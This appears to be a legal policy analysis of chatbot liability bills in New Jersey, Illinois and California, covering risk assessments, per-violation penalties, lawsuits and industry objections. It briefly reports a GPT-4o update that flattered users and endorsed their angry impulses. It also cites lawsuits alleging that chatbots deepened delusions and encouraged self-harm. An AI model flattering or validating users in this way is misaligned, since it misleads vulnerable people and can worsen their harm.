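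None of these studies measured whether chatbots caused self-harm or hospital admissions, and providers could not easily measure this in their monthly assessments either. They see conversations but rarely learn what happens to a user afterward. Serious harm is also so rare that a small company would struggle to detect a change in its frequency. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a companion app with 5,000 weekly users in New Jersey would average seven or eight such users a week. A rise to 11 could be due to a worse chatbot or to chance.

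Scripted tests avoid this problem because a company can run them thousands of times. They are good at detecting when a new version handles a known danger worse than the old one. This is useful to a regulator, even though the score cannot predict how many users will be hurt. The attorney general would do better to set thresholds for specific behavior, such as staying in character after a user mentions self-harm, than to ask every provider for an overall estimate of risk.

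### Is once a month often enough?

NetChoice, a technology trade association, opposes strict liability, arguing that AI systems "continuously evolve through updates, retraining and fine-tuning", so nobody can predict every failure before release. Whatever this means for liability, it is a strong argument for repeated testing. Companies have since replaced the models in all three studies, so the 2025 scores are weak evidence of how today's chatbots behave.

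A monthly test can miss a bad update. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. The company began withdrawing it three days later. A provider that ran its tests on the first of each month would have checked the model before the update and after the withdrawal, and both results could have looked normal. OpenAI tested the update before release, but none of the checks that could block a launch specifically tested for sycophancy.

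A month may be too short to reveal slow harms such as the adult's delusion. A provider that looked only at each month separately could miss a user who was steadily getting worse.

The attorney general could address both problems by requiring scripted tests before any significant update and a review of longer-term trends a few times a year. The power to write rules on mitigation may not extend that far, because the bill fixes the monthly interval. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding "and before any material change to the chatbot" to the assessment duty. The airline would then need an assessment before its vendor switched the help desk to a new model, a change the airline might not otherwise hear about.

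## Penalties, private lawsuits and what a violation could cost

Under A5607, one unlawful decision about stored chats could cost a provider $5,000 or several billion dollars, depending on how a court counts violations. The official statement on the bill specifies a penalty for each violation but no rule for counting them.

### What the state, users and injured people could collect

Besides the civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, the attorney general could seek an injunction (a court order to stop the unlawful practice), according to the statement Pizarro reproduced. EPIC's January model bill lets officials seek civil penalties but sets no amount, so New Jersey's drafters chose the amount for this part of the bill themselves.

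A user harmed by a violation of "certain provisions" could sue in the Superior Court, the state's main trial court, for the greater of actual damages or $5,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

Product liability law sets no fixed award for an injury, so a jury would decide how much the hospitalized adult should receive for his treatment, lost earnings and suffering. New Jersey also allows punitive damages if the defendant acted with malice or willfully disregarded a danger to others. It generally caps them at $350,000 or five times the compensation, whichever is greater, so if the 15-year-old received $1 million in compensation, punitive damages could bring the total to $6 million.

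If the company behind the companion app had also sold the girl's chat log, it would owe the state $5,000 and the girl another $5,000 for the sale, and she could still sue over her injury. The official statement doesn't mention any rule that would reduce one payment because of another.

Giella reports only that users could sue for actual damages, fees and costs, omitting the $5,000 minimum in the official statement, which is the better authority. The minimum makes a large difference in privacy cases, because a user whose log is sold has usually lost no money and might win almost nothing in actual damages. California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, lets people sue chatbot operators for actual damages and attorney fees, according to *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* (Gonzalez, 2026). New Jersey's minimum is five times the cap on statutory damages in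 a Minnesota bill on disclosing the use of AI, which *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, puts at $1,000 per violation.

### Which rules could users enforce?

The official statement does not list the "certain provisions" that users could enforce. Under the model bill, users can enforce the rules on privacy, data security and transparency. The transparency rules cover claims of professional advice and the notice that a chatbot is not human. Only officials can enforce the duty to assess and reduce risks. If New Jersey kept this division, users could sue over the sale of their chat logs, training on their data without consent or a chatbot presented as a doctor, but not over a missed monthly assessment.

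The hospitalized adult would therefore have no separate claim if the lab had skipped its assessments for a year, but his lawyers could use the omission as evidence in his injury lawsuit. The 15-year-old could probably claim $5,000 if the company had trained its model on her messages.

The airline customer's $600 loss would not entitle her to the fixed sum, because no data rule covers wrong advice about a refund. But she might collect $5,000 if the airline kept the log of that conversation for three years.

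### Would a user have to show harm?

The model bill declares that a violation of its privacy or transparency rules "constitutes an injury in fact to a user". That clause is meant to let users sue without showing any further loss. The official statement on A5607 does not mention the clause, and gives the right to sue to a user "who has been harmed by a violation". If the clause is missing from the bill, a provider would argue that breaking a rule does not by itself harm a user.

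New Jersey's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Spade v. Select Comfort* (2018). The case concerned a consumer contract law that gives an "aggrieved consumer" at least $100 if a seller uses an unlawful term. The plaintiffs had bought furniture under contracts with unlawful terms, but the terms had not affected them. The court held that a consumer must have suffered some harm to be "aggrieved", though not necessarily a financial loss. For example, a buyer whose furniture arrived late could sue if an unlawful "no refunds" term had discouraged her from asking for a refund.

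Under that approach, a user could probably show harm if a company had sold their intimate messages, but would find it much harder if the company had only kept their log, unread, for an extra month.

Federal courts are stricter still. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people whose credit files wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists could not sue for damages in federal court if the company had never sent those files to anyone, even though a statute gave them a right to sue. Federal courts call the harm they require "injury in fact", but a legislature cannot satisfy the requirement just by using that term. State courts can apply a looser test, which may be why A5607 sends users to the Superior Court.

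### One storage decision, 500,000 users

Suppose a provider never builds a system to delete old logs. It has 500,000 users in New Jersey, each with 40 conversations more than two years old, and the attorney general sues after the logs have been overdue for deletion for 90 days. A court could count the violations from this one mistake in at least four ways.

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Civil penalty |
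|---|---|---|
| The storage policy as a whole | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each day the policy breaks the rule | 90 | $450,000 |
| Each user | 500,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Each overdue conversation | 20 million | $100 billion |

Even the last row may not be the maximum. The model bill defines a chat log as "any input data" or output, or a record of them, so a single message could count as a log. The figures also cover only what the state could collect. If every user sued and won $5,000, the provider would owe another $2.5 billion.

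The wording favors counting violations by user or by chat log. According to the official statement, the bill forbids a provider to keep "a user's chat log" for too long, which refers to one person's data. A provider could argue that it made a single decision and so committed a single violation, but a rule aimed at policies would more naturally forbid "a policy of retaining chat logs".

The model bill allows a user $5,000 "per violation" of the privacy rules but only $5,000 "in total" for all violations of the transparency rules. The cap makes sense for a notice that must appear every hour, since a heavy user could otherwise collect for hundreds of missed notices. The privacy rules have no cap, which suggests they were meant to let one user collect several times. The official statement on A5607 describes $5,000 per violation and does not mention the cap.

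Other New Jersey bills are clearer about penalties. A2710, on AI relationship simulations, would treat each instance of designing, developing, marketing or making available a banned product as a separate violation, according to BillTrack50. This ties the number of violations to the company's acts rather than its number of users, though it would still leave some disputes. Bill 5089, on labels for AI-generated content, has the same $5,000 penalty as A5607 and specifies a quick court procedure for collecting it. California's AI Transparency Act, which bill 5089 resembles, counts each day of a breach as a separate violation.

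A2710 also sets its penalty at up to $25,000, so a judge could impose less for a minor breach. A5607's penalty is apparently a flat $5,000, so a judge who thought a $2.5 billion total absurd could reduce it only by finding fewer violations.

### How a New Jersey court might limit the total

New Jersey precedents on the consumer contract law support different ways of counting violations. In *United Consumer Financial Services v. Carbo* (2009), a state appeals court upheld a $100 penalty for each member of a class of people who had bought vacuum cleaners on credit. The lender had used the same form contract for everyone, but the court did not treat the form as one violation, which supports counting by user.

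The state's highest court was warier in *Dugan v. TGI Fridays* (2017), a case about restaurant menus that did not list drink prices. It refused to let customers sue as a class under the contract law, partly because it saw no sign that legislators had meant to impose billion-dollar penalties on restaurants for such menus. A chatbot provider would make the same argument about old logs, but the argument would be weaker because A5607 explicitly mentions chat logs and legislators can see that popular chatbots have many users.

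The US Constitution forbids states to impose excessive fines, and it forbids statutory damages that are wildly out of proportion to the offense. In 2022 a federal appeals court set aside a $925 million award against the marketing company ViSalus for about 1.85 million unlawful robocalls, at $500 each, and told the trial judge to consider whether the total was unconstitutionally large. The court did not object to the $500 rate. A chatbot provider could rely on this decision if its total reached the billions, but the test is vague and the provider could raise the argument only after losing the case.

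An attorney general would be very unlikely to demand $2.5 billion over logs that nobody had read, but the number would still matter in settlement talks. A company with a 2 percent chance of losing $2.5 billion has an expected loss of $50 million, and might pay much of that to end a case it would probably win.

### The warning about litigation exposure

EPIC's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* reproduces a passage about this risk from the technology site Gadget Review. The passage cites the ABA Journal for a warning by "Christie" that the bill's statutory damages create "outsized litigation exposure". It gives no first name or job, so it does not show that the speaker is Chris Christie, the state's former governor. It also gives no reasoning or estimate to support the warning.

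Liability under the bill's data rules could grow very large if the law doesn't specify how to count violations, as happened in Illinois. That state's biometric privacy law allows $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, depending on how culpable the company was. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's highest court held that a restaurant chain violated the law every time an employee scanned a finger without having given proper consent. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 employees. The court invited legislators to reconsider the law, and in 2024 they limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind.

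Goldberg and Hansen (2025), in *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE, NOT ARTIFICIAL LITIGATION*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, point out that AI can make mistakes even when companies develop it and people use it properly. The official statement does not distinguish between deliberate and accidental violations, so a software bug that left 500,000 logs undeleted would carry the same penalty as a decision to keep them.

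By contrast, Beverly Brown Ruggia, who spoke for the bill in committee on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America and New Jersey Citizen Action, said that "we can't rely on promises by tech CEOs", Pizarro reported. If promises are not enough, the penalty has to be large enough to change a company's decisions, and $5,000 is too little to do that at a leading AI lab. Suppose a deletion system would cost $2 million to build. If a court counted the whole storage policy as one violation, the company would save $1,995,000 by breaking the law, at least until it faced an injunction. The penalty would be a serious deterrent only if courts multiplied it by the number of users or logs.

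This argument justifies large totals for large companies but not unlimited ones. The penalty would also be oddly trivial for skipping the monthly assessments, the duty most directly concerned with suicide and psychosis. A lab that skipped every assessment would commit 12 violations a year and owe $60,000, which could be less than the assessments cost. Late deletion of harmless chats about recipes, by contrast, could bankrupt a company. To enforce the assessments, the attorney general's power to seek an injunction would matter far more than the penalty.

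Legislators could fix most of this without weakening the bill. They could limit each user to one award for each type of violation, as Illinois did, and replace the flat penalty with a range that depends on intent, harm and the company's size. They could also set a much higher penalty for a missed assessment. Another pending New Jersey bill, A5090, would set a higher penalty for AI platforms, $20,000 for each violation of its duty to prevent certain harmful conduct, but would give careful companies more protection. LegiScan's *NJ A5090* shows that a company could defend itself by proving it made reasonable efforts, and that only the attorney general could sue.

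### Class actions and arbitration

The users' half of the exposure depends mostly on class actions, in which one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Very few of the 500,000 users would sue alone over an old log, but a class action could include everyone who didn't opt out.

Data violations suit this procedure well because the provider usually treats every user the same way. Injury claims don't suit it well because each one depends on the person's history and conversations. A jury could not decide whether a chatbot made the hospitalized adult ill by looking at what happened to other people.

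Neither the official statement nor the model bill mentions class actions, so New Jersey's ordinary rules would apply, which allow a class action only if it is a better way to resolve the dispute than separate lawsuits. In *Local Baking Products v. Kosher Bagel Munch* (2011), a state appeals court refused to let recipients of unwanted faxes sue as a class, partly because a federal law offered $500 per fax, enough to make suing alone worthwhile. A chatbot provider would argue that $5,000 plus attorney fees is a much stronger incentive to sue alone. Users would answer that most people never learn how long a company keeps their logs, so they wouldn't know they had a reason to sue.

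Many users may have agreed not to join a class action. Companies' terms of use often include an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and requires each customer to bring a claim alone. In early 2026, OpenAI's terms for US consumers had such a clause, though new users could opt out within 30 days. A5607 could not simply ban these clauses, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that single out arbitration.

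New Jersey courts require an arbitration clause to be clear. In *Atalese v. U.S. Legal Services Group* (2014), the state's highest court refused to enforce one that did not explain that the customer was giving up the right to go to court. The 15-year-old would have another argument, since minors can generally cancel contracts they have signed. An arbitration clause between a company and its users would not bind the attorney general, who could still seek the full civil penalty.

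Arbitration can also become expensive for the company, which usually has to pay most of the fees. These may run to thousands of dollars per case. If lawyers filed 10,000 individual claims at once and the fees were $2,000 each, the company would owe $20 million before an arbitrator had decided any of the claims.

### Insurance

A provider could not rely on insurance to cover these costs. Liability policies commonly exclude fines and penalties, and New Jersey does not let companies insure against punitive damages. Insurers and policyholders often dispute whether statutory damages count as penalties. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general business policies.

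This would be a bigger problem for small companies than for large ones. OpenAI or Google could pay a $1 million injury award from its own funds. A companion app company with a few employees might not be able to, and if its insurance policy excluded AI claims, the 15-year-old could win her case and collect very little. Legislators could require providers to carry insurance, as New Jersey does for drivers, but the official statement does not mention such a requirement.

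## Illinois HB5044: the same liability clause and the industry's objections

HB5044, the Illinois bill based on EPIC's template, consists almost entirely of the liability clause, so the debate over it in spring 2026 was mostly about strict liability for chatbots. The industry's broadest objection, that an AI system is not a product, is weak. Its objections to what the clause leaves out are stronger, and most also apply to A5607.

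### Two pages of text

Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, a Democrat, introduced the bill on February 10, 2026. It copies the model bill's definitions of a chatbot, a provider and a user almost word for word. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a provider would be liable for "any injury it causes a user through the use of its chatbot", however careful it had been and whether or not it had a contract with the user.

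The Illinois and New Jersey clauses both limit the provider's duty to injuries "to a user", unlike EPIC's template. The Illinois bill had those words eight months before New Jersey's did, so New Jersey's drafters may have worked from the Illinois bill or from a draft that both states received. If so, A5607 probably also contains the words "any injury", though this is unconfirmed.

HB5044 leaves out the rest of the model bill, including its risk assessments, civil penalties and limits on the use of chat logs. An injured user could sue for actual damages, an injunction and legal fees, but there is no $5,000 minimum. Warnick points out that the legal fees still make smaller claims worth pursuing.

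If the three example users lived in Illinois, the hospitalized adult and the 15-year-old would have much the same injury claims as under A5607. The girl might have better evidence, because HB5044 would not require the company to delete her chat log after two years. The airline customer would probably lose, because the bill offers only damages "as allowed under Illinois law", and in *Moorman Manufacturing v. National Tank* (1982) the state's highest court rejected strict liability claims for purely financial losses.

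### A hearing without a vote

The House sent the bill to its Judiciary–Civil Committee on March 4 and back to the Rules Committee on March 27, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *CHATBOT PROVIDER-LIABILITY* (2026). The bill stalled even though its sponsor, Gong-Gershowitz, chairs the Judiciary–Civil Committee. On May 4 her committee and the Consumer Protection Committee discussed it alongside three other AI bills. The notice, the Illinois General Assembly's *House Judiciary* (2026), listed no bills for a vote. HB5044 will lapse unless legislators pass it before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

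The state attorney general's office supported the bill at the hearing. Ashley Hokenson, a deputy attorney general, said the office had reviewed cases in which false information from chatbots had harmed people, The Center Square reported. Most of the lawsuits instead involve suicides and delusions, and the bill would help with false information only if it led to an injury. The bill does not define harm, The Center Square noted.

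Illinois did enact another AI law that year, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. It applies to developers that build the largest AI models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and report dangerous incidents to the state, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and the House passed it 110–0, Capitol News Illinois reported. The law would do little for the three example users because it addresses disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

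### Can something that keeps changing be a product?

NetChoice, a technology trade association, submitted testimony against HB5044 three days before the hearing. It argued mainly that strict liability suits products like brake pads, drugs and electrical parts, which stay the same after manufacture and fail in predictable ways. An AI system, it said, changes with each update, and the same answer can help one user and harm another.

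Drugs are a poor example for this argument. The law treats them as products even though the same pill can cure one patient and injure another, and no manufacturer knows every side effect before launch. Courts deal with this uncertainty partly through rules on warnings. In Illinois, a manufacturer generally has to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about.

Chatbot updates also do little to support the argument, because a company that can change its chatbot for every user overnight has more control over the danger than a manufacturer whose brake pads are already in customers' cars.

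The argument works for injuries that nobody could have foreseen. A provider would have to pay for these if a court read the clause as covering any injury, even without a defect. But many of the serious harms are now foreseeable. EPIC (2026), in testimony for a Maryland bill, listed suicide, self-harm, unhealthy emotional attachment and "AI psychosis" among the harms that chatbots were already causing. A provider could hardly claim that what happened to the 15-year-old or the hospitalized adult was unforeseeable.

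### Is existing law enough?

According to NetChoice, Illinois's fraud and negligence laws already protect users from dishonest or careless providers, and legislators could amend those laws if they found gaps. Garcia's negligence claim in Florida survived alongside her product claims, which lends this argument some support.

EPIC answers that its bill "complements existing authorities", including negligence law, so injured users would gain a claim without losing any. Warnick, who practices product liability law in Illinois, explains that the new claim would help because users have only a negligence claim if a chatbot is a service, and the company can point to "as-is" disclaimers in its terms. To prove negligence, users also need evidence of how the company designed and tested its chatbot, most of which the company holds.

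Later that month, NetChoice undercut its own argument that existing law is enough. Illinois's SB 316, a narrower bill on AI companions, stated that it did not rule out other lawful remedies, "including product liability actions". NetChoice (2026) called this clause one of the bill's most problematic provisions and said it would make developing AI in Illinois "economically impossible". But the clause only preserved claims people already had. NetChoice could reply that it had defended only negligence and fraud law, but then it was asking legislators for less liability than Illinois courts might already impose, and its argument is much less persuasive.

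### Liability without fault

NetChoice also objects that a provider would be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. It calls this "absolute responsibility for uncontrollable harms" rather than liability in any traditional sense.

Illinois has had strict liability for defective products since 1965, when its highest court adopted it in *Suvada v. White Motor*, a case about a truck's failed brakes. But the court required the injured party to prove that the product was unreasonably dangerous, and HB5044 does not clearly keep that requirement.

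Gong-Gershowitz seems to want to keep it. She said in an Illinois House Democrats press release that companies should face "exactly the same standard we apply to any other dangerous product". If that is her aim, she could require proof of a defect without giving anything up, and this objection would be much weaker. The objection is a good one against the current text and applies equally to A5607.

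According to the testimony, the bill "suggests" that a provider would have to pay even if a user misused the chatbot, ignored its warnings or came to harm for reasons unrelated to its design. This is wrong about unrelated harm, because a provider is liable only for an injury that it "causes". The bill does not specify whether misuse or ignored warnings would affect liability. In *Coney v. J.L.G. Industries* (1983), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a plaintiff's misuse of a product reduces the damages, and judges would probably apply the same rule to chatbots. Legislators could settle this by adding a sentence to the bill.

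### GPS prompts and playlists

NetChoice argues that the definition of a chatbot could cover a page of search results, a Spotify playlist description or a GPS prompt. Most of these examples are unconvincing because the definition covers only systems that simulate "interpersonal interactions or conversation". A GPS prompt telling a driver to turn left simulates neither. A search page that answers follow-up questions probably simulates conversation, but it also works much like a chatbot.

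A definition that includes harmless software would put little burden on companies under HB5044, because a company owes nothing until its software injures someone. The same definition would be more burdensome in A5607. If a New Jersey court held that a playlist assistant was a chatbot, its provider would have to assess it every month for risks of harm and let users download their logs.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made this complaint about Maryland's SB 827, which includes the model bill's data and testing rules. In *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime in SB 827* (2026), BSA argued that requiring monthly tests and consent for training would burden many low-risk systems "with few benefits to consumers". The objection is fair for the tests but weaker for consent, because users may tell even a low-risk chatbot things they want to keep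 private.

### Start-ups and seat belts

NetChoice predicts that companies would avoid developing AI applications rather than risk unlimited liability. It offers no evidence for this, and the makers of cars and drugs have stayed in business under strict liability. But Warnick notes that some businesses have left Illinois in recent years and people commonly cite its litigation climate as one reason.

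The American Innovators Network, which represents about 30 start-ups, made a narrower argument. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, warned that rules unlike those of California and New York would create "a compliance puzzle that only deep-pocketed corporations can solve" (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). His objection makes more sense for rules about notices or data than for liability. Manufacturers already sell the same goods across states with different product liability laws, and HB5044 does not require companies to build a separate design for Illinois.

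At the hearing, the network's representative, Zach Kahn, said that differing state standards could hurt start-ups and favor big companies. Representative Daniel Didech replied that every carmaker has to install seat belts, whatever its size. Kahn agreed that core safety rules were important but said that strict and broad liability could disproportionately hurt small companies, according to The Center Square.

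Kahn made the stronger argument in this exchange. A seat belt rule specifies what a manufacturer must install, while HB5044 requires only that a provider not cause injury. A small company can budget for a known safeguard more easily than for a lawsuit of unknown size. That is a good reason to define what counts as a defect, but not to exempt small companies, because a 15-year-old needs the same protection regardless of the size of the company that runs her companion app.

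### Who controls the risk?

In the most useful industry objection, BSA argued in Maryland that each company should answer for what it can control, and that a developer often cannot see how a business customer uses its model. HB5044 gives the same duty to everyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot, regardless of what they control. A lab could face a claim over a danger that a companion app's instructions created.

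BSA would replace strict liability with a duty of reasonable care, ideally accompanied by a list of steps that satisfy it. This would give companies more certainty, but a user injured despite those steps would receive nothing, and the list could quickly become outdated.

Warnick reports that two Illinois Senate bills, SB 3502 and SB 3590, remained active after HB5044 stalled. SB 3590 lists the grounds for a lawsuit and limits deployers' liability, which addresses much of BSA's objection while keeping product liability. It also gives businesses a reason to test. If a company used a high-impact system without documented testing and risk management, a court would presume the product was defective unless the company proved otherwise.

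### The bills that companies prefer

In other states, technology companies have supported chatbot rules that leave out strict liability. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska, all of which resembled a law that Oregon legislators had just passed. The bills typically required chatbots to remind users that they were not talking to a human and to prevent responses that encourage suicidal thoughts, with extra rules for minors.

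The bills also had new limits. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could include popular ones from Meta and Google. The bills restricted lawsuits by users, and the most restrictive let only the attorney general enforce the rules. They also narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child. Arizona's rules for minors, for example, applied only to account holders, so a child using a chatbot without an account would not be covered.

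Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The similar wording suggests coordination but does not prove that Google wrote all six bills. McQue later went further and described Google as drafting such laws.

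The industry gives better reasons for some of these limits than for others. Businesses have long argued that private lawsuits encourage frivolous claims, and BSA adds that a single enforcer would interpret the rules consistently. But an attorney general with a small staff may bring few cases. Bagchi told Transformer that companies cannot verify a user's age without invading privacy. But he was criticizing Hawaii's bill, which already required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor. Under that bill, as under A5607, a company could rely on the signs of age it already has.

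The exemption for built-in chatbots is the hardest to defend. It might make sense for an airline's help desk, but it could also exempt an affectionate character inside a social media app. The 15-year-old could meet the same character in a standalone app, and the danger to her would be the same. An exemption based on what a chatbot does would exempt the help desk but not the character.

### What the Illinois debate suggests about A5607

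The liability clause will probably be the hardest part of A5607 to pass. In Illinois, leading AI companies accepted a law that made them publish safety plans, a cost they can estimate, while trade groups fought a clause that would let juries decide how much companies pay. New Jersey's sponsors could weaken the opposition's best arguments by borrowing from SB 3590 to state that a plaintiff must prove a defect and to divide responsibility between developers and the businesses that use their models.

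Illinois legislators never voted on HB5044, and bills often miss deadlines because a committee runs out of time, so the delay does not show that most legislators oppose strict liability for chatbots. The bill's history also provides no evidence about how the clause would work, because no Illinois court has had to decide whether it requires a defect and no company has had to choose between redesigning a chatbot and withdrawing it from the state.

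## California SB 243: duties for companion chatbots

California's SB 243 regulates how companies run companion chatbots and leaves liability for injuries mostly to existing law. Since January 1, 2026, companies have had to avoid misleading users into thinking these chatbots are human, keep a plan for users who mention suicide, and take extra care with users they know are children. Anyone injured by a breach can sue. In September 2026 the state enacted a longer law, SB 1119, which will replace the rules on known children.

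### Which chatbots count as companions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like answers and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". One sign is that it can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do, regardless of its intended purpose, a general-purpose assistant that remembers its users and chats warmly with them could well qualify. SB 1119 uses the same definition and carries Adam Raine's name, so legislators evidently thought the definition covered ChatGPT, the chatbot he used.

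The law excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical help. It also excludes video game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

The word "only" makes the first exclusion narrower than it looks. In *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter (2025) warn that a hotel's virtual concierge might count as a companion if it takes bookings but also has a chatty personality and asks returning guests about their last stay. That seems a stretch, because few people would use a hotel's booking assistant to meet their social needs. Their example of a "study buddy" that encourages students over many sessions is more convincing.

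### Notices, suicide protocols and reports

The duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. An operator must give notice that the chatbot is artificial, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. The operator must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

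SB 243's most important provision bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, and operators must publish details of the protocol online.

It is less clear whether a company breaks the law if it has a sensible protocol but its chatbot misses a single message about self-harm. The company can argue that it still "maintains" a protocol, while a user would answer that a protocol has to work in practice. The company has the better argument about an isolated miss, but not if its chatbot regularly ignores such messages.

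If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user they are talking to AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. An operator that never learns its users' ages may avoid these duties.

From July 1, 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that describes their protocols and states how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year, without identifying users. The Daily Journal notes that the law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but offers no guidance on which methods are suitable. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. A company could report more than its rival because its users are in greater distress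 or because its software detects distress better.

SB 243 passed the Senate 33 to 1 and the Assembly 59 to 1, but a trade group and an advocacy group both criticized it, according to VonCannon and colleagues. The Computer and Communications Industry Association said it could burden tools not designed as companions, while the Tech Oversight Project called it "worse than doing nothing". The second criticism is too harsh, since the law at least makes every operator prepare for suicidal users, but its protections for children are thin.

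### Who can sue

A person who "suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Like A5607, the law does not specify how to count violations. If each reminder a chatbot fails to give counts as a separate violation, an injured teenager could claim at least $30,000 for 30 missed reminders.

SB 243 has no civil penalties, which leaves a gap in enforcement when a violation harms no one. If a companion app had no suicide protocol but none of its users came to harm, its operator would be breaking the law, but nobody could sue for damages under SB 243. California prosecutors might still act under the state's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. A5607 would let New Jersey collect a penalty even if no user had been injured.

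If a second app follows every rule and a user still harms herself, she has no claim under SB 243. Under A5607, she could sue over the injury without showing that the app broke a rule, though she might have to prove that the chatbot was defective.

She could also sue in California under ordinary product liability or negligence law, because SB 243 leaves other duties and remedies in place. The Raine family's lawsuit relies on those laws. A company cannot defeat such a claim just by showing it complied with SB 243, although a jury might treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. A violation could help her case, since California courts can presume that someone who breaks a safety statute was careless.

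Since January 1, 2026, another California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. Companies can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm at all. Neither this law nor SB 243 declares that a chatbot is a product, so California plaintiffs may still have to persuade a court that it is one. A5607 would settle that question in New Jersey.

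### The three users under California law

If the three example users lived in California, only the 15-year-old would have a good claim under SB 243. Her app is a companion chatbot, and it never directed her to help, so the company apparently lacked the required protocol. She would still have to prove that this failure led to her injury. Her medical costs would probably exceed the $1,000 minimum, so the minimum would make little difference to her award. A5607 would also give her an injury claim, which could cover everything about how the character treated her, including the affection that SB 243 allows.

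The hospitalized adult would probably gain nothing from SB 243. His assistant may count as a companion chatbot, because he had begun using it for more than office work. But he knew it was software and was not suicidal, and none of the law's duties deals with delusions. He would have to sue under existing law, while A5607 would at least establish that the assistant was a product.

His case would be different if the delusion had led to thoughts of suicide. In July 2026 a California man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. A suicide protocol should prevent such encouragement, so facts like these could support a claim under SB 243 if the conversations took place after the law took effect.

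The airline customer has no claim under SB 243, because the law excludes bots used only for customer service. Even if the airline's bot were friendly enough to fall outside that exclusion, SB 243 does not require its answers to be accurate. A5607 would cover the bot, but she probably could not recover her $600 under it either. It would let her sue if the airline sold the log of her conversation, a sale that SB 243 does not address.

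### Lawsuits in the first year

SB 243 has produced little visible enforcement. Only one reported lawsuit appears to rely on it. In late 2026, Nadeze Connelly, a mother in the San Francisco Bay Area, sued Google and the maker of PolyBuzz, a role-playing app, alleging that her nine-year-old daughter could reach sexually explicit role-play without any age check. The suit invokes California's "new chatbot law", according to Focal News' *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026), published on December 4. That law is presumably SB 243, because the main duties in SB 1119 had not yet taken effect.

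Connelly may find SB 243 hard to use. Its rule on sexual content applies only if the operator knew that the user was a minor, and an operator that never checked ages will deny knowing. The rule covers only images and direct suggestions that a minor engage in sexual conduct, so written role-play could fall outside it. Google would be liable under SB 243 only if it counts as an operator. If its role was to offer the app in its store, a court would have to decide whether that counts as making the platform "available" to users.

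State officials outside California have been more active against chatbot companies. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight attorneys general who announced cases against OpenAI in October 2026 came from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They coordinated the suits and used the same lawyers.

### How California extended the law in 2026

Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual interactions with them. He promised to develop another bill the next year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, then proposed a ballot measure but halted it after other advocates objected to bypassing the legislature.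 Legislators built on the measure's framework in two parallel bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023.

| Bill | Main purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1119 | Safety rules for children's use of companion chatbots | Signed September 10, 2026 |
| AB 2023 | Assembly counterpart of SB 1119 | Dropped August 30, 2026 |
| SB 300 | Stricter limits on sexual content for minors | Dropped August 30, 2026 |
| AB 1988 | Pauses in conversations during a crisis | Inactive by late August 2026 |
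| SB 867 | Restrictions on companion chatbots in toys | Had passed one chamber by late August 2026 |

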